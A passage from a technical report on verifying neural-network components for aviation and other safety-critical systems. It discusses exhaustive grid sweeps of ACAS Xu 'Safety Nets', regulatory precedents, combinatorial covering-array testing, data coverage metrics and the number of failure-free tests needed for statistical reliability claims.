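Christensen and colleagues argue that the sweep automatically meets several of EASA's objectives. For the generalisation bound (LM-04), they replace a statistical estimate with an exact figure. The combined system has no errors at any grid point, so its error rate against the table is zero regardless of how often each point comes up in service. For tests against requirements (LM-10 and IMP-11), they treat every table entry as a requirement, and the sweep tests them all. They make similar arguments for the objectives on stability, robustness and complete verification.

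The arguments for LM-04 and LM-10 are sound if the table is accepted as the specification. The claim about IMP-11 is premature, because that objective concerns the component installed on the aircraft's type of computer, and Christensen and colleagues report results from a workstation. They could fix this by repeating the sweep on that type of computer. Even if it were 100 times slower than the workstation, the sweep of the vertical system would take only about two days.

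EASA's published guidance is a bigger obstacle because it excludes components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. Meeting every objective in the guidance would therefore not be enough to certify a collision avoidance system.

### Rounding, mistakes in the table and scale

The grid is coarse in places. In the horizontal system, the distances on the grid are 25 feet apart when the intruder is very close, but the last three are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The system therefore treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000, and one at 44,100 feet as if it were at 48,000. Directions on the grid are nine degrees apart.

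The original table-based design instead blends the scores of the surrounding grid points, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose both choose the advice with the highest score. At one grid point "weak left" scores 10 and "clear of conflict" scores 8, while at the next they score 4 and 8. For an encounter 45% of the way from the first point to the second, blending gives "weak left" a score of 7.3, so the original design advises "clear of conflict". A Safety Net rounds to the first point and advises "weak left". The sweep establishes what the Safety Net will do in every such encounter, but it provides no evidence that the rounding is harmless. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the space between grid points to future work.

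The table may also be wrong, and a Safety Net reproduces its errors exactly. If real pilots react more slowly than the designers' model assumes, some advisories will come too late but still pass the sweep. In some encounters, no advisory can prevent a collision, such as when two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre.

Point-by-point agreement also does not show that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart, because each advisory changes the flight path and therefore the next encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this loop by working backwards from unsafe situations and found the compressed system unsafe. That system had no stored corrections, so the finding does not apply to Safety Nets, but a Safety Net would need the same kind of analysis.

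Scale is a further problem, because the two programs cover only part of what the full standards require. The horizontal program fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The vertical program covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard goes up to 10,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid of similar spacing for the full standards would have about 1.2 billion points per network for ACAS Xu, about 22,000 times as many as in their horizontal program, and 130 million for ACAS Xa, about 32 times as many as in their vertical program.

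A sweep would still be possible. If ACAS Xu still needed 40 networks and each query still took 20 microseconds, one processor would finish in about 11 days. Memory is the harder limit. At the same error rate of 0.35%, the system would need about 168 million corrections, which even in a compact format would take up roughly 3.5 GB, about seven times the memory of that flight management computer. Christensen and colleagues therefore describe their work as a demonstration of the method and warn against using their figures to estimate the size of a certified system.

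### Whether the network is needed at all

The comparison with 4 GiB overstates how much space the Safety Nets save, because that figure is for a much larger table. A Safety Net issues only the best advisory at each grid point. Listing those advisories at one byte each would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than half the size of the matching Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better storage format would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the vertical list to about 17 MiB.

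In these two examples, the networks therefore save no memory, and a list would be much easier to certify. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams also reproduce the table exactly and are another alternative. A network could still be worthwhile on a much larger grid, where a plain list would not fit and the network might need few corrections, but nobody yet knows how many.

If a buyer cannot inspect a small learned component but can run it on every input, they can record the results in a table of inputs and outputs. They can check the table against the specification, correct it, and install it in place of the component if the contract allows this. Hidden memory and rounding differences then stop mattering, because the component is no longer on the aircraft. The buyer would still need to verify the code that looks up the outputs, but the usual methods for ordinary software work for that.

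### Proof between the grid points

The idea of a safety net for ACAS Xu is older than the German work. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid of networks and table extracts, with a guarantee that also covers the space between grid points.

They divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. For each box, they used the network's weights to calculate which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. A box passed if the table also gave each of those advisories somewhere in that box. For every box that failed, they stored the table's entries. During flight, a checking function finds the box that contains the current encounter, then uses the stored entries if the box has them and the network if it does not.

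The checks began with DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates a range certain to contain the network's outputs for each box of inputs. Because this range may be too wide, DeepPoly can show that a box passes but not that one fails. It went through all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower, exact tools, including Reluplex, then took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network, to check the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided.

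The resulting guarantee covers infinitely many encounters without rounding, but it is less strict near the boundaries between advisories. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at others, the network may give either anywhere in the box. The table gave a single advisory in 87% of boxes, so this leeway applies only to the other 13%.

The method also needs far more computing time than a sweep. To keep it manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters in which vertical separation was already lost, which left 304,000 boxes. Letting the speeds vary would have produced about 36.8 billion, and at the same pace the exact tools would have needed more than 600 years. They argued that the fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. The guarantee for other speeds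 depends on that assumption.

| | Hybrid of Damour and colleagues | Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Outputs |
| Coverage | All encounters in each box, at fixed speeds | Grid points, with other encounters rounded to them |
| What counts as correct | Any advisory the table gives in that box | The table's advisory at that point |
| Main cost | Proof time | Memory for corrections |

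A buyer with the table but not the weights could therefore build a Safety Net around a supplier's network, but could not build the 2021 hybrid.

### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators already give credit for complete testing in some cases. DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, covers custom chips for aircraft and separates simple devices from complex ones. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to tell them apart. A device is simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it performs correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". Developers of simple devices can produce much less documentation of the development process.

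Developers have to justify calling a device simple by examining its design, including how many functions, interfaces and clocks it has, and how many states it can move between. Test results alone are not enough, so a buyer who can only run the device cannot justify the label. Developers of a simple device must still define its functions, verify them completely, control its configuration and check that each unit matches the design. The FAA also warns that a device made entirely of simple parts may itself be complex.

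A Safety Net would be a borderline case. It has few inputs, keeps no memory between queries, and can be tested completely. But a network with thousands of weights is hard to describe as simple data processing, and a full system would combine dozens of networks with correction tables and rounding code. The definition is for custom chips, so it would cover a network directly only if engineers built the network into one. For software, DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing as an alternative method. It may replace a verification activity when a program is simple and isolated enough for developers to bound its inputs and outputs.

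The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts complete testing for a narrower purpose. A reactor may have several identical protection computers, and a single design defect could disable all of them at once. Operators usually guard against this common-cause failure with a backup of a different design. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lets an applicant eliminate such a failure from further consideration by testing, if the tests meet strict criteria:

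- They include every possible combination and sequence of inputs.
- For analogue inputs, they cover the whole operating range and defined values above and below it.
- They exercise every path through the logic and every transition between states.
- They check every output against an answer set in advance.
- The tested system accurately represents the one that will be installed.
- The results account for the system acting when it should not.

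These criteria largely match the four conditions for a proof. The first addresses hidden memory by requiring every sequence to be tested. The criterion on analogue inputs cannot be met literally, because a continuous quantity has infinitely many values. Rounding inputs to a grid is a possible workaround, since the component then receives only values that testers have tried, but the NRC would have to accept this as sufficient.

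Few real devices qualify. The NRC notes that, apart from some relatively simple designs, digital systems cannot be fully tested. Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* that an earlier version of the criterion "has never proven to be practical" for a typical device. Some suppliers have tried to use it. The reactor company AREVA submitted a revised method for testing 100% of the combinations in its priority module, which chooses between competing commands to the same equipment, as Wells (2011) informed the regulator in *AREVA NP Technical Report ANP-10310P*.

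Both regulators therefore accept that a complete test can replace some of the other evidence, but not all of it. Neither wrote its rule with learned components in mind.

### The Military Aviation Authority's argument against testing alone

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) takes a firmer line on AI. In its 2025 notice, it wrote that nobody can feasibly test an AI implementation in every situation it might meet, and that such testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Its argument has four parts:

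- AI implementations resemble conventional complex programmable elements, the MAA's term for complex software and programmable hardware.
- Testing such elements in every foreseeable operating condition is infeasible.
- Testing cannot take the place of development assurance.
- Developers should therefore acknowledge that the component may behave anomalously, and mitigate this.

The MAA's position relies heavily on the comparison with complex elements. Its wording is close to the DO-254 definition of a simple device, with the same references to deterministic tests, correct functional performance, foreseeable operating conditions and anomalous behaviour. The MAA seems to have treated all AI as complex. This is reasonable for a camera-based detector but less so for a small network that takes three rounded numbers and returns one of five advisories. The number of possible inputs to a function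 does not depend on whether it was trained or coded by hand.

If "operating conditions" means the component's inputs, the MAA's claim that testing them all is infeasible is false for the Safety Nets, because testers can try all 36.5 million points of the vertical system in half an hour. But the MAA's phrase "all foreseeable operating conditions" also covers conditions outside the component, such as a faulty sensor, a second intruder, a pilot who ignores the advisory or a processor that answers too late. Most of these are not points on the grid. The MAA is right that nobody can test everything for the aircraft as a whole. It is also right about components that work on images, because their possible inputs outnumber those anyone could test by well over a thousand orders of magnitude.

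Whether testing can replace development assurance depends on why developers need that assurance. One reason is that tests normally leave gaps, so authorities also want evidence of careful work. For the learned function itself, testing every input removes this reason. Assessors do not need to know how Christensen and colleagues chose their training settings, because a bad choice would only have led to more corrections.

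But development assurance also covers questions that testing the component against its specification cannot answer. Someone must show that the table itself is right, using evidence from how its designers modelled aircraft and pilots, reviewed the results and ran simulations. Someone must also verify the programs that round the inputs, look up corrections and run the sweep. A bug in the sweep program could have skipped a thousand points without anyone noticing. Configuration control must then ensure that the installed version is the one that was swept. The MAA's point still applies to all this work, although most of it concerns conventional software and documents, for which established methods exist.

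The MAA's conclusion about anomalous behaviour needs only a small change for a Safety Net. Developers have already found and corrected every output that departs from the table at a grid point, so the stored corrections are the mitigation for those anomalies. Other advisories may follow the table but still be wrong for the encounter, because of the rounding or a mistake in the table. More sweeps would not find these, so developers have to look for them in simulations and flight trials.

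## Pseudo-exhaustive testing and combinations of a few inputs

Testing every possible input is practical only for components with very few possible inputs. If each failure depends on only a few input variables, testers can instead cover every combination of values for each small set of variables, which takes far fewer tests. Engineers call this pseudo-exhaustive testing. It suits a buyer who can run a component but not look inside it, as long as that component's failures do depend on only a few variables at a time.

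### From circuits to software

Pseudo-exhaustive testing began with digital circuits, where an output usually depends on only some of the inputs. Suppose a chip without memory has 40 on/off inputs and 20 outputs, and no output depends on more than ten inputs. Testing every combination of all 40 inputs would take about 1.1 trillion tests, but testing each output with every combination of the inputs it depends on takes at most 1,024 tests per output, or 20,480 in total. Engineers can see from the wiring which inputs can reach each output.

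Software has no such wiring diagram. Kuhn and Okun explain in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software* (2006) that testers can divide a program into units, but a single unit usually still has too many possible inputs to test them all, and faults also arise from interactions between units. Kuhn and Okun instead rely on the observation that, in the kinds of software researchers had studied, failures occurred when a few variables, typically three to six at most, had particular values. If no failure depends on more than *t* variables, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of *t* inputs will trigger every failure.

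### Building a covering array by hand

A set of tests with this property has *t*-way coverage, and a compact table of such tests is a covering array. Two-way coverage is also called pairwise coverage.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to cope with night, rain, a dirty lens and crowds, each of which is either present or absent. The four conditions have 16 combinations. Any two of them have four, so pairwise coverage takes at least four tests. For night, rain and a dirty lens alone, four tests are enough:

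- none of the three
- rain and a dirty lens
- night and a dirty lens
- night and rain

These four tests have no room for crowds. Only the top two take place by day, so one of them needs a crowd and the other must not have one. The same reasoning applies to any two of the tests, because any two have one condition in common that the other two lack. All four tests would therefore have to differ from each other on crowds, which is impossible when the only options are "yes" and "no". A table with five tests works:

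| Test | Night | Rain | Dirty lens | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns now contain all four combinations of their values, but the table has only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations. For example, no test takes place on a dry night with a clean lens, so a detector that failed only in those conditions would pass.

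The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten on/off inputs have 1,024 combinations, but LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows 13 tests that cover every three-way combination. Twenty inputs with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that 180 tests can cover every pair of input values.

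If each input has *v* values, a *t*-way suite needs at least *v*ᵗ tests, because any *t* inputs have that many combinations of values. For fixed *v* and *t*, the suite grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so adding values or raising *t* enlarges it much more than adding inputs does. For the 20 inputs with ten values, four-way coverage needs at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice.

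Finding the smallest possible array is hard, but programs such as ACTS, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), find reasonably small ones. These programs can also leave out combinations that cannot occur. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), nine of the 34 valid tests together cover every valid pair.

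### The evidence that few inputs interact

Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They combined their own analysis of a NASA system with earlier studies of medical devices and internet software. The NASA percentages below come from a later summary in *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019).

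| Software | Evidence | Conditions needed to trigger a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls over 15 years | One or two in 97% of cases; never more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports on early releases | One or two in more than 70% of cases; never more than six |
| NASA scientific data system | 329 error reports from development and testing | One in 67% of cases, up to two in 93%, up to three in 98% |

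By 2023, researchers had also studied databases and network software and had still not found a failure that needed more than six variables to trigger it, according to Kuhn's NIST presentation *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2023).

This pattern makes sense for human-written code. A program often reaches faulty code only when a decision has a particular outcome, and most decisions involve few conditions, as in the avionics code that Hayhurst and colleagues described.

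The records probably understate the number of failures that need many conditions. The medical device study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail for researchers to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is harder to reproduce, so engineers are less likely to diagnose it. The records also exclude failures that have not happened yet.

Kuhn and colleagues accept that testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause the worst failure, so they suggest using the history of similar software. If no failure in a type of application has ever required more than four conditions, testers might cover all five-way combinations to be safe. Kuhn and colleagues also limit the claim to software whose inputs have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

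### The collision avoidance experiment

Kuhn and Okun tried the method on a small program from TCAS, the airliner collision avoidance system. The program takes 12 inputs about two aircraft and produces one of three outputs to keep them apart vertically. Other researchers had already made 41 faulty versions by hand. Two thirds of these had a single change, such as a different constant, a dropped condition, or "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to".

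Kuhn and Okun picked a few values for each input and generated covering arrays from them. They then used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, on a formal model of the program to work out the correct output for each test. They estimate that people could have checked only a few hundred tests without this automated oracle.

Two pairs of the faulty versions were equivalent, and the mistake in another had no effect when the program ran, which left 38 faults to find.

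| Coverage | Input combinations | Tests run | Faults this suite found | Found by this and all smaller suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 100 | 156 | 20 | 20 (53%) |
| 3-way | 405 | 461 | 28 | 28 (74%) |
| 4-way | 1,375 | 1,450 | 34 | 34 (89%) |
| 5-way | 4,220 | 4,309 | 36 | 38 (100%) |
| 6-way | 10,902 | 11,094 | 37 | 38 (100%) |

The paper gives the number of possible combinations as 230,400, but the values it lists multiply to 460,800. By either count, the suites used a small part of the total.

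The 100% figures are cumulative, and no single suite found all 38 faults. The five-way suite missed two that smaller suites had found, and the six-way suite missed one. Kuhn and Okun explain that the arrays left some inputs open and the model checker filled them in, so a smaller suite could by chance find a fault that a larger one missed. But a complete six-way suite includes every combination of six or fewer values, so it should find any fault that such a combination triggers. At least one of the faults therefore seems to have needed particular values of more than six inputs.

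The experiment still shows that covering arrays are an efficient way to find ordinary programming mistakes. But Kuhn and Okun did not run an equal number of random tests for comparison, so it is less clear how much of the result is due to the arrays.

### Tests of a sensor for nuclear plants

Few real devices can meet the US nuclear regulator's criteria for complete testing. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University, working with NIST, studied whether combination testing could come close enough. Their test device was a pressure and temperature sensor that the university had adapted from a drone autopilot with more than 10,000 hours of flight time.

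Elks and colleagues tested two of its functions on the real hardware, at about one test every 0.4 seconds. One function calculates the pressure, and the other, a Kalman filter, reduces noise in the result. They chose typical, boundary and extreme values for each input, then tested the pressure function at every level of coverage from two-way to six-way and the filter from two-way to five-way. They ran 13,411 tests in all. The report gives a total of 9,748, but that counts only the filter's tests.

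The tests exposed three defects in code that had flown for years. The filter did not guard against division by zero or numbers too large to store, and the pressure function accepted readings outside its valid range. The pairwise tests found all three defects, and thousands of further tests found no others.

Pairwise coverage did not guarantee finding even this fault. The filter divides by the sum of three inputs, so the division fails when they add up to zero. One pairwise test happened to set all three to zero. Values of 5, 3 and −8 would also have caused the failure, but nobody had chosen them. The fault depends on a relation between inputs, and testers found it because zero is a natural value to try.

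The filter has only five inputs, so its five-way suite contained every combination of the chosen values, but these were only six of the billions of values that each input can take. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the testers chose them. *Defining and Characterizing Methods, Tools, and Computing Resources* (Elks, Tantawy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the project, assumes that testers have the source code and the design documents. The 2019 team used the code to help choose values and check coverage. A buyer with only the finished device would have to choose values using the data sheet.

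Elks and colleagues see "strong potential" in the method, but list several things they had not yet done, including running the tests on versions with planted faults. Without that, they could not say what share of faults the method finds. They also warn that the method may miss other kinds of defects, such as memory leaks and some timing errors.

### Where a neural network differs

The argument from circuits does not apply to neural networks. In an ACAS Xu network, every neuron in the first layer adds up all five inputs, and every output depends on all of those neurons, so the wiring cannot show that any input is irrelevant.

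The choice of test values is also harder to justify. In the TCAS experiment, the values for vertical separation included 399 and 400, 499 and 500, 639 and 640, and 739 and 740, pairs that appear to lie on either side of thresholds in the program. If a programmer wrote "greater than 400" instead of "at least 400", a test at 400 could reveal the mistake. Between thresholds, the program presumably treats all values alike, so one value can represent the rest.

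Nobody specifies thresholds for a trained network. Its advice may change somewhere between 400 and 499, at a point that moves whenever another input changes. Testers should use the boundaries in the requirements, but the network's boundaries may be elsewhere. One value can safely represent a whole range only if the system rounds its inputs before the network receives them, as the Safety Nets do.

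The premise that few inputs interact is the most doubtful of all. Suppose a component has ten inputs with ten values each, and it fails at exactly one of the 10 billion combinations. A six-way suite needs at least a million tests. If it has exactly a million, it includes the fatal combination about once in 10,000 tries. The odds depend on how many inputs the failure needs:

| Inputs that must have particular values | Chance that a million-test six-way suite triggers the failure |
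|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Certain |
| 7 | 10% |
| 8 | 1% |
| 9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

A failure at a single point is an extreme case, and a network's failures usually spread over a region. But because neurons add up their inputs, that region may depend on the inputs' total. Suppose the ten inputs run from 0 to 9 and the component fails when they add up to more than 85. It then fails for 1,001 combinations, all with most inputs at or near their maximum. The suite would still have no more than about a 10% chance of including one, even though the inputs and the rule are simple.

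If a component is fast, testers can run every combination instead of relying on the premise. Christensen and colleagues measured 46 microseconds a query, and at that speed one processor could run all 10 billion combinations in a little over five days. At the nuclear sensor's 0.4 seconds a test, running them all would take about 127 years, while a million tests would take less than five days. Combination testing therefore helps most when each test is slow, as with real hardware, detailed simulations or flight trials.

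### What recent models show

Kuhn's 2023 list of open research questions included whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only a few factors. Some evidence now exists, but it comes from image and text classifiers and from models that answer questions about images, not from aircraft or weapons.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, gave vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the questions' text in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 400 pairs of image damage and text damage. They ran all 400, so they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

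The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of changes on 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. Testing one change at a time would have missed all these failures.

Wan and Wang then treated the type and strength of each kind of damage as four factors, for which 25 tests can cover every pair of their values. They compared several ways of using 25 tests on each question.

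| Choice of 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| Random | 43% and 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% and 68% |
| Order learned from failures of other models | 80% for both |

The arrays did better than chance, but even the best of the 64 did worse than starting with the strongest damage. Many failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors, which pairwise coverage can miss. Four-way coverage would have required running all 400 combinations.

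The same experiment shows that the number of tests needed for pairwise coverage depends on how testers define the factors. With four factors, it takes 25 tests. If testers instead treat the image and the text as two factors, each with 20 damaged versions, it takes all 400 combinations. A supplier could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage in either case.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) got more encouraging results for average accuracy. They tested five image and text classifiers with one or two changes at a time, such as blur and brightness, and trained another model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. It predicted overall accuracy with an error of less than 7%, using 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. Tests of one or two changes are therefore very useful for predicting average performance. But a good average can hide dangerous exceptions,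 as it did for the Qwen models, and predicting accuracy does not test any particular combination.

Setting all 12 inputs of the TCAS program fixes everything it can respond to, but a combination of image conditions such as "night, rain, dirty lens, crowd" describes countless photographs. A detector that handles one of them may fail on another, so testers need many images for each combination and have to estimate an error rate for that combination instead of recording a pass.

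A buyer can still use covering arrays to search systematically for failures with relatively few tests and without access to the model's weights. EASA already asks for performance results on all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. But passing these tests is evidence about untested combinations only if failures depend on a few inputs.

### Measuring what the data cover

A more modest use of combination coverage is to measure which combinations of meaningful features a data set contains, and so find situations the developers never trained or tested on. This use doesn't depend on how failures arise.

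The basic measure is the share of possible combinations that appear in the data at least once:

coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here *D*ᵗ is the set of *t*-way combinations in the data and *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid ones. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on/off features and four rows of data: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The six pairs of features have four combinations each, 24 in all, and the data contain 19 of them, or 79%.

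The missing combinations can be more useful than the percentage. In these four rows, the second and third features always have the same value. If they stood for rain and a dirty lens, the two would always appear together, and a network could not learn from the data which one makes pedestrians hard to see. A tester who counted rainy images and dirty-lens images separately would not notice this.

Few data sets cover everything that is possible, so Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compare one data set with another. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is the share of combinations in one set that the other lacks:

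difference = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

If *S* is the training data and *T* is data from service, a result of 0 means that the training data contains every combination found in service, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

The researchers illustrated this with 21,151 satellite images from southern California and 10,849 from northern California, in which a model had to detect whether an aircraft was present. According to Kuhn, they divided each of 12 image features into three ranges. A model trained on the larger, southern set did worse on northern images, but a model trained on the smaller, northern set did not do worse on southern ones.

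Coverage may explain this. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. The northern set was smaller but contained more distinct pairs. This single comparison between two regions illustrates the idea but does not establish it, and Kuhn says much more work is needed on how coverage relates to accuracy.

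### The handwritten digits study and its critics

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work. The method suits governments that buy a model without the rights to examine it, because it uses only the data and the model's outputs.

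They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Pairs of pixel values would have meant little, so they gave each image four features:

- which digit it shows
- whether that digit contains a closed loop
- how much ink it has
- which of 25 regions it falls into on a map drawn by another network, an autoencoder, which places similar images near each other

They called an image "covered" if every pair of its feature values also appeared in the upright images.

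| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

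The last two columns are the best evidence in the study. At every angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images, so the measure can pick out difficult test cases in advance. But the network could also do badly on covered images. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were covered, and it got 79% of those wrong.

Cody and colleagues also report that coverage tracks accuracy, but this is true of only one of the two difference measures. Accuracy falls steadily as more of the pairs found in the upright images go missing from the rotated ones. A buyer would care more about the opposite difference, the share of pairs in the new images that the network never saw in training, but this share hardly changes between 15 and 90 degrees. In the satellite example, however, this second measure matched the drop in performance. These two studies therefore do not show which measure to use to predict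 accuracy from coverage.

The correlation also disappears without the autoencoder's map, because the closed loop and the amount of ink barely change when a digit rotates. The researchers knew that rotation was the problem and added a feature that responded to it, but a buyer of a new component usually doesn't know what will go wrong.

In another experiment, a network trained on three angles did better on new rotations than one trained on a single angle, with 85% accuracy on covered images compared with 75%. Cody and colleagues attribute this to its better coverage. But its training set was also larger, with 12,000 images compared with 9,000, and included digits rotated by 30 degrees, one of the three angles in the test. These differences in training data could explain the higher accuracy.

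The study responds to a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues, who argued that structural coverage of neural networks could mislead. They wrote that dividing continuous values into ranges creates a huge space of combinations, and that natural inputs occupy only a tiny part of it while adversarial inputs occupy most of the rest. In their early experiments, coverage was also unrelated to the number of natural inputs that a network got wrong. Cody and colleagues say their own results "clearly falsify" these experiments.

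That goes too far. Li and colleagues criticised measures of what happens inside a network, such as neuron coverage, while Cody and colleagues measured features of the data, such as closed loops and regions on a map. They argue that this amounts to measuring the network's input layer, but the input layer receives pixels, not these features. Both findings can be true. Comparing two sets of natural images does avoid the objection about adversarial inputs, because the comparison leaves out combinations that appear in neither set.

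Later work tries to improve the features and find other uses for the measure. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) uses a learned measure of similarity between examples to help coverage predict mistakes. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses set differences to choose which examples to label next. The digits study gives reason for caution about this use, because further training on uncovered images alone did not improve the network's accuracy.

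NIST and Virginia Tech run a joint programme to bring these methods into practice. It aims to show that a test environment adequately covers the conditions a system may meet in the real world. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes training courses and a tool called CoDEX for exploring what a data set covers. Staff from the Defense Department's operational testing office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended the programme's first workshop in September 2024. So far the programme has published methods and tutorials. No authority in this report accepts a coverage figure as sufficient evidence of safety.

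### Covering combinations of outputs

Testers can also work backwards from the outputs, an approach sometimes called reverse n-wise testing. They list the combinations of outputs that the component should be able to produce, then look for inputs that should lead to each one.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes LV-CIT, a method that tests combinations of labels in networks that give an image several labels at once. For a network that labels people, dogs and bicycles, pairwise coverage would require images with both a person and a bicycle, each without the other, and neither, and the same four combinations for the other two pairs. These images could reveal that the network reports a person whenever there is a bicycle, because its training images rarely showed a bicycle without a person.

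Outputs are more practical to cover than inputs because there are usually few of them and the specification names them. But each combination of outputs can arise from a vast number of inputs, so one example of each is a very small sample. Testers also need to know the correct output in advance, or they may count a wrong answer as coverage.

### Who chooses the features

All these measures depend on which features the testers chose to list. Kuhn mentions a crash in which a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and counts it as a two-factor failure. The factors are easy to name after the crash, but testers would have needed to list both "colour of the vehicle ahead" and "brightness of the sky" beforehand, among hundreds of other candidates. If either was missing, they could have reached 100% pairwise coverage without testing a white truck against a bright sky.

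Coverage depends on the ranges as well as the features. If "light level" can only be "day" or "night", a data set with no images at dusk can still have full coverage. Most measures also count a combination as covered after a single example, so one rainy night image in a million would be enough to cover rain at night. A supplier who picks the features, the ranges and *t* can make almost any data set look complete.

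A buyer should therefore draw up the list, starting from the operational design domain, accident reports and the experience of the people who will use the system. In defence, the list should include what an enemy might change, such as camouflage, decoys and jamming, although an enemy will look for changes that aren't on it.

The buyer can measure the coverage of its own test data without help. Comparing the test data with the training data normally requires access that suppliers refuse, but a list of the combinations that appear in training would be enough. A supplier could label its training data with the buyer's features and share only that list, which would reveal much less than the images themselves. The buyer could then focus its tests on combinations missing from the training data.

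## Statistical testing and the failure rates it can support

Covering arrays help testers find failures, but they cannot show how often a component will fail in service, because they give rare combinations as much emphasis as common ones. Statistical testing estimates the failure rate by drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in service, and counting the failures. It requires only a component to run, a test oracle and a good knowledge of the profile, so a buyer can do it without the model's weights.

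### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a component fails on a fraction *p* of demands, a demand being one occasion on which it has to act. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough tests that a component failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

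n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For one failure in 10,000 demands, this comes to 29,956 tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.6 billion |

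Extra confidence is fairly cheap, but each tenfold improvement in the claimed rate takes ten times as many tests.

A component has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that fails once in 20,000 demands, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure. If a failure occurs, the testers can keep the component and extend the series to about 47,400 tests, allowing no further failures, or the developers can correct it and the count restarts from zero.

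Retraining makes it easy to abuse the second option. If a supplier submits 20 versions of a model, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A buyer therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

### One failure in a billion hours

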